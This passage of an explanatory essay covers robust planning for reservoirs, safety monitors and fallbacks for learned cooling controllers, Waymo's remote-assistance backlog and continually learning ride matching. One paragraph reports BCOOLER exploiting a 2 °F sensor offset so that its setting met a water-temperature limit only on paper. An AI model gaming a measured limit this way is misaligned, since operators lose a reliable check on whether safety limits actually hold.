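In the dam example, holding the water is worth 10 − 100*p* a season, where *p* is the probability of a flood, and releasing it is worth 0. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, holding is worth −5 at worst, so the robust choice is to release. That choice gives up 5 a season if *p* is still 0.05.

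The equation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, so dynamic programming still works and the calculation stays manageable. But together these probabilities can describe unrealistically bad weather that turns wet whenever the reservoir is full and dry whenever it is empty. Requiring one climate to apply to every state is more realistic, but it generally makes the best policy much harder to find.

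Designers can build the uncertainty set in several ways. A confidence interval from the records is the easiest, but it reflects only the old climate. Designers can also use a collection of climate scenarios, as long as they accept that the models may share errors. Another option is to allow every distribution within a fixed distance of the recorded one. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

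*D* = Σ *P*(*s′*) ln [ *P*(*s′*) / *P*₀(*s′*) ]

where *P*₀ is the distribution in the records. For a flood probability of 0.15 against a recorded 0.05, it is

0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) = 0.070

so a limit of just over 0.070 brings *p* = 0.15 into the set.

Distributionally robust offline learning applies this idea to a fixed set of records. The learner estimates *P*₀ from the records, then optimises for the worst distribution within the chosen distance. In effect, it gives more weight to the bad outcomes in the records. If 50 of 1,000 recorded seasons had floods, using *p* = 0.15 is equivalent to counting each season with a flood three times and each season without one 0.89 times.

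A fixed distance limit keeps its margin however many records there are, unlike the penalty in pessimistic treatment policies, so it protects better against a change in the environment. But reweighting can't add an outcome that the records don't contain. If the 1,000 seasons contained no flood, any distribution with floods would be infinitely far from *P*₀, and the learner would still assign floods zero probability. Someone would have to add floods to the model by hand or use another measure of distance.

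### Why proof takes decades

The operator could instead keep holding water until the records show that the climate has changed. A simple calculation for the invented dam can illustrate how long that would take, but the result is not a published finding.

Suppose the true flood probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.15. The operator compares how well the two values explain the seasons since the change. Each flood multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.15 by 3, and each season without a flood multiplies it by 0.89. In logarithms, a flood adds 1.10 and a season without one subtracts 0.11. The average gain per season is

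0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11 = 0.070 (using unrounded values)

This equals the distance above, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average rate at which evidence for the new distribution accumulates.

If the operator wants the data to be 20 times as likely under the new climate as under the old one, the total log-likelihood ratio must reach ln 20, or about 3.0. At an average gain of 0.070 a season, that would take about 43 seasons. The actual average is a few seasons longer, because only a flood can push the total past 3.0, and it usually overshoots. At a loss of 5 a season, the operator loses more than 200 before the evidence reaches that threshold.

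The calculation also assumes that the operator knows when the change began and has only two flood probabilities to compare. Long runs of wet or dry years, which critics of Milly and colleagues emphasise, would slow detection further. But waiting for the ratio to reach 20 limits false alarms, because if the climate hasn't changed, the chance that it ever does so is at most 5 per cent.

### The price of caution

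Planning for the worst case avoids this wait but ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose the operator believes there is a 10 per cent chance that *p* has risen to 0.15 and a 90 per cent chance that it is still 0.05. Holding is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 a season on average, and planning for the worst case gives this up to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 5. That may be sensible if a flood could kill people, but the payoffs should then include those deaths, and if they already do, planning for the worst case counts the danger twice.

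Another way to reduce excessive caution is to minimise the largest regret across the possible climates. Suppose the operator can also hold half the water, which halves both the gain and the damage.

| Policy | Worth at *p* = 0.05 | Worth at *p* = 0.15 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | +5 | −5 | 5 |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hold half | +2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

By this standard, holding half is best. Real damage tends to rise faster than the water level, which would strengthen the case for this compromise. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, a one-metre rise in the reservoir level increases flood damage by more than 60 per cent.

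The limits of the uncertainty set can affect the robust choice more than the records do. If the highest value of *p* in the set is 0.09, holding is worth at least +1 and is the robust choice. If it is 0.11, holding could be worth as little as −1, so releasing is the robust choice. By the same calculation as before, telling 0.11 from 0.09 would take about 1,300 seasons. Designers therefore have to choose a limit that no realistic record can confirm, and they should report how the chosen action changes with the limit.

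No limits on *p* can protect against a consequence that the model leaves out. Releasing water seems safe for any *p* only because the example gives releasing water a value of 0 with or without a flood. The model contains no droughts, but releasing water after several dry years could leave a city without enough to drink.

### Fixed rules and adaptive ones

An adaptive rule changes its decisions as evidence comes in. It doesn't have to wait for a likelihood ratio of 20. If *w* is the probability that the climate has shifted, holding is worth

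5(1 − *w*) − 5*w* = 5 − 10*w*

so the operator should release once *w* exceeds one half. Suppose climate models give the shift a 20 per cent chance at the start. The old climate is then four times as likely as the new one, so a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough to make them equally likely. The total needed is ln 4, or 1.4, which takes about 20 seasons on average, again plus a few for the overshoot. The rule will sometimes switch when nothing has changed, but the operator can switch back, since the river gauge keeps recording floods whichever action the operator takes.

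Waiting for a ratio of 20 would be right for someone who initially gave the shift only about a 5 per cent chance. This supports Milly and colleagues' view that climate science should inform the decision even when the river records are inconclusive.

Other indicators may respond faster than the number of floods. If a normally distributed indicator shifts by one standard deviation, it provides 0.5 units of evidence a year, so the total reaches 3.0 in six years. In Cohen and colleagues' scenarios, less snow and earlier melting bring more of the year's water early, so the date by which half the year's water has passed is a promising indicator of seasonal change. Total annual flow would be a poor indicator of flood risk, because changes in it had no reliable relationship with changes in floods. Any adaptive rule relies on such a relationship continuing.

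Rules can also adapt from day to day by using weather forecasts. Kergus and colleagues designed a system for the Hoa Binh dam that combines a simple controller learned from data with a planner that updates the controller's storage target. In simulation, the system did better than the dynamic programming policy. They argue that planning during operation can respond to new river conditions, while a policy optimised for one period may do worse in another.

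A 2026 study of Lake Oroville tested how well forecast-informed operating policies work when forecasts are bad (summarised by the research centre CW3E in *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty*, 2026). It mainly measured the required flood pool, the space that operators must keep empty to handle a flood safely. The researchers scaled four past floods up to sizes expected once in 100, 200 or 300 years, then generated 100 sets of synthetic forecasts for them using a method published in 2025.

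| Policy | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | Plans the releases again every day | Worked well with the original forecasts but varied most across the synthetic ones |
| Risk curve | Releases water when too many forecasts exceed a storage limit | Varied less, and training on synthetic forecasts appeared to make it more robust |
| Simple inflow rule | Uses a cautious forecast of inflow over one to five days | Was less sensitive to forecast errors but needed more empty space |

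For floods smaller than the 300-year size, nearly all the policies needed much less empty space than Oroville now reserves. The planner's results show that a policy that adapts quickly can still be fragile, because it may respond to a wrong forecast. How heavily designers weighted flood risk often mattered more than the type of policy.

These tests cover larger floods but not a different climate, because a scaled flood keeps the shape and timing of the original. CW3E reports that from 1990 to 2019 the reservoir could have refilled after the releases, because enough water arrived later in each year. It warns that early releases may be riskier where late inflows, such as snowmelt, are less reliable. Oroville could become such a place, because northern California's snowpack shrinks in all 97 of Cohen and colleagues' scenarios.

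## Data-centre cooling and driverless taxis: operating limits and fallbacks

A dam policy that does well in every plausible climate usually gives up some performance if the climate stays the same. Engineers of cooling plants often accept instead that a learned controller will sometimes be wrong, and they limit the harm it can do. On this view, the controller doesn't have to be robust if the system around it is. Fixed limits rule out dangerous actions, a monitor checks the results, and a simpler, already trusted fallback controller takes over when something goes wrong.

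Cooling suits this approach because almost every plant already has a trusted controller. Going back to it usually costs only electricity.

### From advice to direct control

Large buildings and many data centres use chilled water for cooling. Chillers cool the water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat outside. Simple feedback loops hold the equipment to setpoints, which are target values such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. In most plants, operators choose the setpoints using hand-written rules.

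From 2016, a machine-learning system recommended cooling setpoints to Google's data-centre managers, who decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40 per cent in the cooling systems. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that this result hadn't been peer reviewed and that others couldn't reproduce it.

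DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how the system began to control the cooling directly in 2018. MacSurfer's news story *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* reports that savings grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. More training data may explain the growth, but so may changes in weather and computing load.

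*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) seems too strict in not counting Google's cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

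### Two trials in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their controller, BCOOLER, on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They compared it with a set of rules from Trane, a building-management company. BCOOLER and the rules alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Energy use was 9 per cent lower with BCOOLER at the university and 13 per cent lower at the other site.

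Alternating the controllers by day works well in a changing environment, because a slow change affects both about equally. The partners had also tuned Trane's rules before the trials, so the baseline was probably stronger than the rules in an ordinary plant. But neither trial covered a full year. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs close to capacity and the controller has few choices.

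Luo and colleagues had less than a year of historical logs from the old rules, which kept many setpoints at the same value throughout. The logs therefore contained almost no information about the effect of other settings. Neural networks trained on them predicted energy use well, but the predictions did not depend on the proposed action, so the networks were useless for choosing actions.

The team found this fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. For example, running two chillers at a low load should use more energy than running one. The team then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, although there was about ten times as much data from the old rules. The savings are therefore weak evidence for learning from historical records alone. BCOOLER also retrained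 every day and tried promising but uncertain actions in 5 per cent of its decisions, so its policy was not fixed.

Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how the company supplements its sensor records with simulated conditions that its data centres have not yet experienced. Meta trains its cooling controller in a simulator because trial and error in a live data centre could overheat the servers.

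### What changed during the trials

Weather and load varied from hour to hour, but the plants changed too. Dirt and mineral deposits build up in a chiller over months and make it less efficient, until cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Several times during the trials, engineers also changed the software that turned BCOOLER's decisions into commands. These are all examples of concept drift.

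BCOOLER sometimes made use of such faults. In one example, the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe. BCOOLER could set the chiller to 47 °F and get water at 45 °F. This saves energy, but if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the controller retrained or something else intervened. Luo and colleagues don't report such an incident, though they did record a jump after a recalibration.

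A frozen controller, one that is no longer updated after training, would be unable to adapt to later changes. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, compared a frozen controller with a regularly retrained one in a test environment built from campus building data. The frozen controller's performance got significantly worse over time, while the retrained one adjusted.

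### A production data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 15 to 20 months of historical logs from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China, without a simulator or exploration. The policies set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the rooms. The baseline was the data centre's usual PID control, in which each unit reacts to its own sensors through a simple feedback formula.

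Between January and December 2024, the policies ran for more than 2,000 hours, and the cold aisles never exceeded the 25 °C limit. The data centre's operator let the policies control only four cooling units per room at first, then six, then all 10 or 11. PID control therefore still ran most of the cooling at the start and could have made up for some of the policies' mistakes.

| Energy used by the air-cooling units, as a share of the servers' energy | Room A | Room B |
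|---|---|---|
| PID control, two days in May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Learned policy on all units, one to two days in autumn | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Reported reduction | 21% | 20% |

These are the largest savings in a reported range of 14 to 21 per cent. They come from comparing a few autumn days with afternoons in May, so part of the difference could be due to the season. Zhan and colleagues also compared the hours just before and after the learned policy took over all the units, when server load and water temperature were steady, and energy use still fell clearly. In a longer test on four units in Room B, the learned policy ran for two weeks and PID control for the next two. The learned policy used less energy at every level of server load.

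The percentages cover only the cooling units in the server rooms, not the plant that chills the water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers, but the team found no noticeable effect on the temperature of the incoming water or the speed of the pumps. The saving is about 1 per cent of the servers' own consumption.

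To compare other algorithms, the team built a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C. Conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic method described in connection with sepsis treatment, used little energy but exceeded the temperature limit. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because an action common in the records can still overheat a room.

Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new records and retraining the policy every few months. The policy stays fixed between updates, so it relies on server load and temperature readings to reflect any change in conditions.

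### How an action gets approved

BCOOLER makes a decision every five minutes. Each one passes through several checks:

1. The software generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. All of them satisfy 59 fixed rules, such as keeping each chiller's setpoint between 40 and 52 °F.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and 24 other quantities, including temperatures and flow rates, over the next 15 minutes.
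3. The software discards any combination that might break a limit on these quantities.
4. From what remains, it usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.
5. The building's own management system checks the action again and can change it before it reaches the equipment.

In the third step, a combination survives only if

*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*

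where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions, *σ* their standard deviation and *u* the limit. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. If the standard deviation is 0.5 °F, the sum is 44.7 and the combination passes. If it is 1 °F, the sum is 45.2 and the software discards it.

Only the fixed rules on settings are certain to hold. The limits on temperatures and flows depend on predictions from ten networks, all trained on the same data. Their predictions may differ for an unfamiliar action, which makes *σ* larger, but a newly recalibrated sensor can bias them all in the same direction while *σ* stays small.

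The plant therefore needs a monitor that checks the actual results. Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or if no combination of settings passed the checks. Staff at either end could also switch BCOOLER off, but someone at Trane had to switch it back on manually. Google's data centres have similar safeguards. CFOtech's *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres* reports that the local control system verifies each action before carrying it out, and ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* says people can take over if an action looks too risky.

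Writing the limits was hard. Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old rules broke them too. BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the old rules did, which is good enough for an office but does not prove that the plant can never leave its limits.

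### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed a stricter version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that performs well but that engineers can't fully verify, a simple fallback controller that they can, and a monitor that switches control between the two.

The central idea is the recoverable region *R*. This is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits, whatever happens within a stated set of disturbances *W*, such as changes in heat load. Let *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) be the state that follows when the controller takes action *a* in state *s* and disturbance *w* occurs. The monitor lets a learned action through only if

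*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) is in *R* for every *w* in *W*

and otherwise hands control to the fallback.

Suppose the plant starts in *R*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it within its limits. The monitor approves the learned action only if the next state will also be in *R*. Otherwise the fallback acts, and it too keeps the plant in *R*. The same argument applies at every later step, so the plant never leaves its limits. The proof doesn't depend on the learned policy, so it holds even if that policy is outdated or random.

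The proof does depend on *f*, *R* and *W*, and engineers work these out from past measurements too. Take an invented server room that must stay below 27 °C. If the cooling goes wrong, the temperature rises by at most 0.3 °C a minute. The monitor checks every 5 minutes, and the fallback needs 6 minutes to stop a rise. In the worst case the trouble starts just after a check, so the room warms for 11 minutes before the fallback takes effect. The monitor has to switch at

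27 − 0.3 × (5 + 6) = 23.7 °C

or below. The company then installs denser servers, and the fastest possible rise becomes 0.5 °C a minute. With the old threshold, the room could reach 23.7 + 0.5 × 11 = 29.2 °C. The fallback is as reliable as before, but the monitor now calls on it too late.

A threshold of 21.5 °C would restore the guarantee, but the monitor might then switch constantly if the room normally runs at 22 °C. Checking every minute is better because it allows a threshold of 23.5 °C. Drift tests like those used in hospitals would be too slow to act as the monitor, but they could show that the figure of 0.3 is out of date.

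If the fallback lacks the capacity to remove the heat, changing the threshold for switching to it won't help. A plant with a broken chiller on the hottest day of the year may have no states left from which it can recover. BCOOLER's switch is also weaker than a true Simplex monitor because it may switch only after a limit has been broken. A delay of a few minutes does little harm in a shopping centre but could be dangerous in a chemical reactor.

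Switching back to the learned controller needs a separate condition. If it returns as soon as the temperature falls below 23.7 °C, the plant may switch repeatedly between the two controllers. A designer can require a lower temperature for some time before the return, as the balloon simulator did with battery charge. Trane's manual switch is more cautious because someone can look for the cause first, but the plant loses savings while it waits for that person.

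### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A milder remedy is to change the learned action just enough to make it acceptable. Schoellig and colleagues list safety filters and barrier functions among the protections designers can add to a learned policy.

A barrier function *h* measures how far the plant is from its limit. For the server room it could be 27 minus the temperature. The filter might require that each step use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin:

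*h*(next state) ≥ 0.8 × *h*(current state)

At 22 °C the filter allows the room to warm by up to 1 °C in the next step, but at 26 °C by only 0.2 °C. If the learned action would exceed this limit, the filter substitutes the closest action that stays within it. This works only if the filter predicts the next temperature well, so it has the same weakness as the Simplex monitor when the plant changes.

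Zhan and colleagues used a simpler correction. They averaged each new action with the previous four, which prevents sudden swings. But each step lasts five minutes, so a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to be applied in full.

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tested a learned correction on a simulated chemical reactor that can overheat uncontrollably. A neural network estimates the cost *c*(*s*, *a*), which is how far the reactor will be from its target temperature and product concentration. Before each action, the software moves the action a small step in the direction that lowers this cost:

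new *a* = *a* − *η* × (slope of *c* with respect to *a*)

where *η* sets the size of the step. The network's design forces *c* to be convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of the action, so the slope never leads into a false minimum. The restriction makes the cost estimates less accurate than an ordinary network's, but the corrections based on them worked better.

The test covered a start-up and two changes of product. The scale below runs from 0, for the worst run by the simple feedback controllers that generated the training data, to 100, for their best run.

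| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that imitates the records, average of three tasks | 39.5 | 71.3 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, average of three tasks | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, average start-up | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, worst start-up | 72.7 | 81.1 |

The correction greatly improved a weak policy and lowered a strong policy's average score by only two points. The higher score for the worst start-up matters more because a safety layer should mainly prevent bad runs, and preventing them may justify a small average loss. But that score comes from one run out of 100, so chance could explain some of the gain.

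The experiment doesn't test a changed environment, because the reactor behaved the same way in the test as in the simulated records used to train both the policies and the cost network. If the cooling jacket became less effective, the policy and its correction could both be wrong. Durkin and colleagues' method also pushes actions towards lower predicted cost without enforcing a hard limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the temperature stays safe.

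### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis also rely on fallbacks. When the software can't choose an action, the car can slow down, pull over or stop, and it can request help from a remote worker. The worker answers a question about the situation, but the software still drives the car.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many taxis operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, stopped at junctions and held up other traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

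Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers in California are supposed to do, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

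By this account, the driving policy could mostly handle the change, and the bottleneck was the fallback. How safe it is to stop also depends on how many cars do so at the same time. Stopping is a safe response for one car on a quiet street, but much less so for dozens of cars at busy junctions that fire engines may need to cross.

### When the whole fleet needs help

A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars shows how quickly this can happen. Each car normally requests help once every four hours, and a worker takes one minute to answer. The fleet therefore averages 3.3 requests a minute. Eight workers should normally be enough, because if the requests are independent, more than eight arrive in fewer than 1 minute in 100.

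If a power cut makes each of the 800 cars send a request once per 20 minutes of driving, 40 requests arrive each minute at first, but the workers can answer only eight. Cars stop while they wait, so the queue grows until only 160 are still moving and sending eight requests a minute. The other 640 stand still, and each waits about 80 minutes for an answer.

Doubling the staff to 16 would cut the wait to 30 minutes, but 480 cars would still be stopped. Keeping up would take 40 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the requests to one per 100 minutes of driving would let the original eight just about keep up.

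Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It announced an update that gives the cars information about local power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency plans and expand its training for police and fire crews. The update makes sense given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed. However, it removes a human check in the unusual conditions for which Waymo had introduced it, so more now depends on the driving policy. It also addresses only power cuts, and an earthquake or a mobile network failure could still leave the whole fleet in need of help.

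A change in the environment reaches every controller in the area at once, and controllers that run the same software tend to respond in the same way, so many may need the fallback at the same time. Engineers often plan fallback capacity as if failures were independent, which is reasonable for flat tyres and broken sensors but not for these changes. A company can test whether its fallback can cope by simulating how the entire fleet responds to a power cut, including the queue for remote workers, instead of testing one car at a junction where the traffic lights are out.

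Cooling plants are less exposed to this problem because each has its own fallback. If Google's cloud-based controller lost contact with every data centre at once, each plant's local control system could take over independently. But a heatwave makes it harder for every plant in a region to get rid of heat, whichever controller is running.

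## Ride matching that keeps learning

A fallback limits the damage when a learned policy no longer suits its environment, but it doesn't improve the policy. Continual learning tries to improve it by letting it keep learning during deployment. The American ride-hailing company Lyft has used this approach since 2021 to match drivers with passengers. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), nearly all of whom worked at Lyft, call the system the first documented ride-matching algorithm that learns and improves in real time.

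The project began in early 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced demand for rides. Drivers left more slowly than passengers, and the two groups later returned at different speeds in different places. Lyft concluded that its algorithms had to handle sudden shocks and long driver shortages better.

### How Lyft values a trip

Every few seconds, Lyft's software matches all the waiting requests with the available drivers together. Always sending the nearest driver immediately can waste time. In Azagirre and colleagues' example, driver B is two minutes from a passenger and driver A is three minutes away. A moment later, a second passenger appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to the first passenger and A takes the second, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total, compared with eight if A takes the first and B takes the second.

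The software gives each possible pair a weight and chooses the pairs with the highest total. The older weights took little account of where a trip would leave the driver. The new ones include the value *V*(*s*) of a driver's state *s*, which is the average amount a driver in that place at that time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of that state is $225. The weight of a trip is

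*r* + (1 − *p*)(*γ*ᵈ *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*))

where *r* is the expected fare, *p* the chance of a cancellation, *d* the length of the trip, *γ* the discount factor and *s′* the state at the destination.

Suppose a driver's present state is worth $150. A $20 trip leads to a place worth $140, and a $15 trip leads to one worth $170. Without discounting or cancellations, the weights are 20 + 140 − 150 = 10 and 15 + 170 − 150 = 35, so the $15 trip is the better match.

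### Updating the values during the day

Earlier systems of this kind learned the values from a large set of past trips, then used them unchanged for perhaps a week. Lyft's software updates them after every round of matching:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *α* [ *r* + *γ*ᵈ *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the value calculated from the latest trip and the old estimate, and the learning rate *α* sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate. If the Oakland driver gets a $45 trip to a place with a discounted value of $196, the value calculated from the trip is $241. With *α* = 0.1, the estimate rises from $225 to $226.60. A driver who waits earns nothing, so each round without a match slightly lowers the estimated value of the driver's state.

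Many combinations of place and time have few trips to learn from, so Lyft builds each value from shared factors, such as the map square, time of day and type of vehicle. Azagirre and colleagues considered a neural network too opaque for such an important system.

A high learning rate adapts quickly but also follows noise. If values estimated from single trips typically differ from the true value by about $20, then with *α* = 0.1 the running estimate closes 90 per cent of a sudden gap in 22 trips, but it is typically off by $4.60 even in a stable city. With *α* = 0.01, the typical error in a stable city is only $1.40, but the same adjustment takes 229 trips. Because *α* never shrinks to zero, the estimates never settle completely.

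On New Year's Eve in Miami, demand rose and drivers were scarce. The estimated values climbed above those of the previous week, stayed higher for several days and then came back down. The estimates responded correctly to the shortage, but these changes don't measure how much the resulting matches improved.

### Testing by switching back and forth

The usual way to test a change, giving it to a random half of users, doesn't work for matching because both halves share the same drivers. Suppose a new algorithm would raise the share of requests that find a driver from 80 to 90 per cent if everyone used it. With half the passengers on each algorithm, both groups might see 85 per cent, and the test would show no difference.

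Lyft instead used a switchback experiment, which alternates the two algorithms across a whole region, as the BCOOLER trials did with cooling controllers. In a simplified version, one algorithm, chosen at random, runs in the first hour and the other in the second. A week later they run in the opposite order, so each algorithm gets the same hours of the week. The analysts discard data from just before and after each switch.

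Most measures took two to three hours to settle after Lyft switched to the new algorithm, because the software can move drivers only by giving them trips. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours, which meant fewer blocks per week and a longer experiment.

The share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13 per cent, cancellations by passengers fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Azagirre and colleagues also report more than $30 million a year in additional revenue, but this figure comes from Lyft's internal estimation models.

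The experiment is good evidence that the new system was better than the old one, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from continual learning. The old matching ignored most long-term effects, so much of the improvement may have come from just counting the value of the destination. To separate the two effects, Lyft would have had to also run a frozen copy of its learned values. When researchers compared a frozen model with one retrained daily on Puffer, the average difference was small.

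A switchback experiment also misses slow effects. If the new matching gradually changed where drivers started work, that change would affect the hours when the old algorithm ran too.

### Code suggestions that learn from users

Cursor is a code editor with a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post by the company. The model learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

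0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent when *p* is below 25 per cent.

Training raises the probability of suggestions that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of the others. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor must release each new version before it can calculate the next improvement. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

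Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. Like Lyft, Cursor compared its new system with an older one, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of updating every two hours.

### Predictions that change their own data

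Each match moves a driver, so it changes which matches are possible later. If the software learns that drivers earn more downtown, it favours trips that end there. More drivers then compete for the same passengers, so the value of being downtown falls. The software would keep changing the data it learns from even if nothing else in the city changed.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of such effects. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results when a model with settings *θ* is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on that distribution:

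*PR*(*θ*) = E[ error of *θ* on *z* ], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it produces when deployed. A stable model may not be optimal, because stability compares it with other models only on the data it produces, and each of those models would produce different data if deployed.

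A version of one of their examples illustrates the difference. Suppose a ride company predicts the probability *q* that a driver downtown will find a passenger within ten minutes. The higher *q* is, the more the company advertises, which attracts passengers, so the true probability is 0.6 + 0.2*q*. The error is the average squared difference between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the driver finds a passenger and 0 otherwise.

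| Prediction *q* | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.83 (optimal) | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

At 0.75 the prediction is exactly right, so there is no reason to retrain. The higher prediction is slightly wrong but has a lower average error, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Retraining leads to the stable point in this example. If the company starts by predicting *q* = 0.5, the data show 0.70. If it then predicts 0.70, the data show 0.74, and further retraining gives 0.748 and so on towards 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the error function is smooth and curved enough and the data depend weakly enough on the model. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, and this limit is smaller when the data depend less on the model.

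When the response is strong, retraining may never settle. Suppose the airport always has a shortage of drivers unless the company sends extra ones, which it does only when the predicted probability of a shortage is at least one half. If the model predicts 1, the company sends drivers and there is no shortage, so the retrained model predicts 0. The company then sends no extra drivers, the shortage returns, and the next model predicts 1 again.

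In the airport example, the model that serves passengers best always predicts a shortage and is always wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines whether predictions are valuable when they shape the data but remain hard to tell from the true outcomes. A controller's predictions are valuable only if they lead to good actions, so low prediction error is not enough.

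Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. Lyft's data also depends on events such as New Year's Eve and pandemics, so the point at which its values would be stable keeps moving.

### The case against freezing a policy

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They name four sources of change after deployment, all of which can occur in ride matching:

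| Source of change | Example in ride matching |
|---|---|
| The system's own actions | Matches move drivers to other parts of the city |
| The environment's dynamics | Fewer people commute |
| The goals | The company decides that short waits matter more |
| New situations | A festival attracts crowds to an area with few earlier trips |

The new situations largely reflect gaps in the training data that show up only when the policy is in use. Behdin and colleagues think such gaps are unavoidable because the world is far more complex than any policy a computer can represent. A frozen policy therefore gets worse over time, and they see retraining as a temporary fix because the policy then starts to get worse again.

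Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where the system can't reach the best possible policy with its limited capacity, data and computing time, and keeps receiving a trustworthy reward signal. A checkers program that has solved the game doesn't qualify, because it has nothing left to learn.

Behdin and colleagues support their position with the examples of Lyft, Cursor and a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. The frozen policy failed as friction increased, while the one that kept learning still worked. The pendulum illustrates the problem clearly, but the researchers chose a change that would make a frozen policy fail, so the result doesn't show how often real environments change that much.

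### Objections and replies

Many companies already retrain their models on a schedule. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of adaptation, and they count retraining as continual learning if the system triggers it itself. But they object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, so the system can adapt only as well as those people understand the environment.

The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Suppose a frozen policy loses an extra $100 a day for each day since its last update, and an update costs $5,000. Updating every ten days is best, at an average cost of about $1,000 a day. If the loss grows by only $1 a day, an update every 100 days is enough, and the average cost falls to about $100 a day. Scheduled retraining is hard to improve on when losses grow this slowly, but it can't help with a shortage of drivers that begins and ends within one evening.

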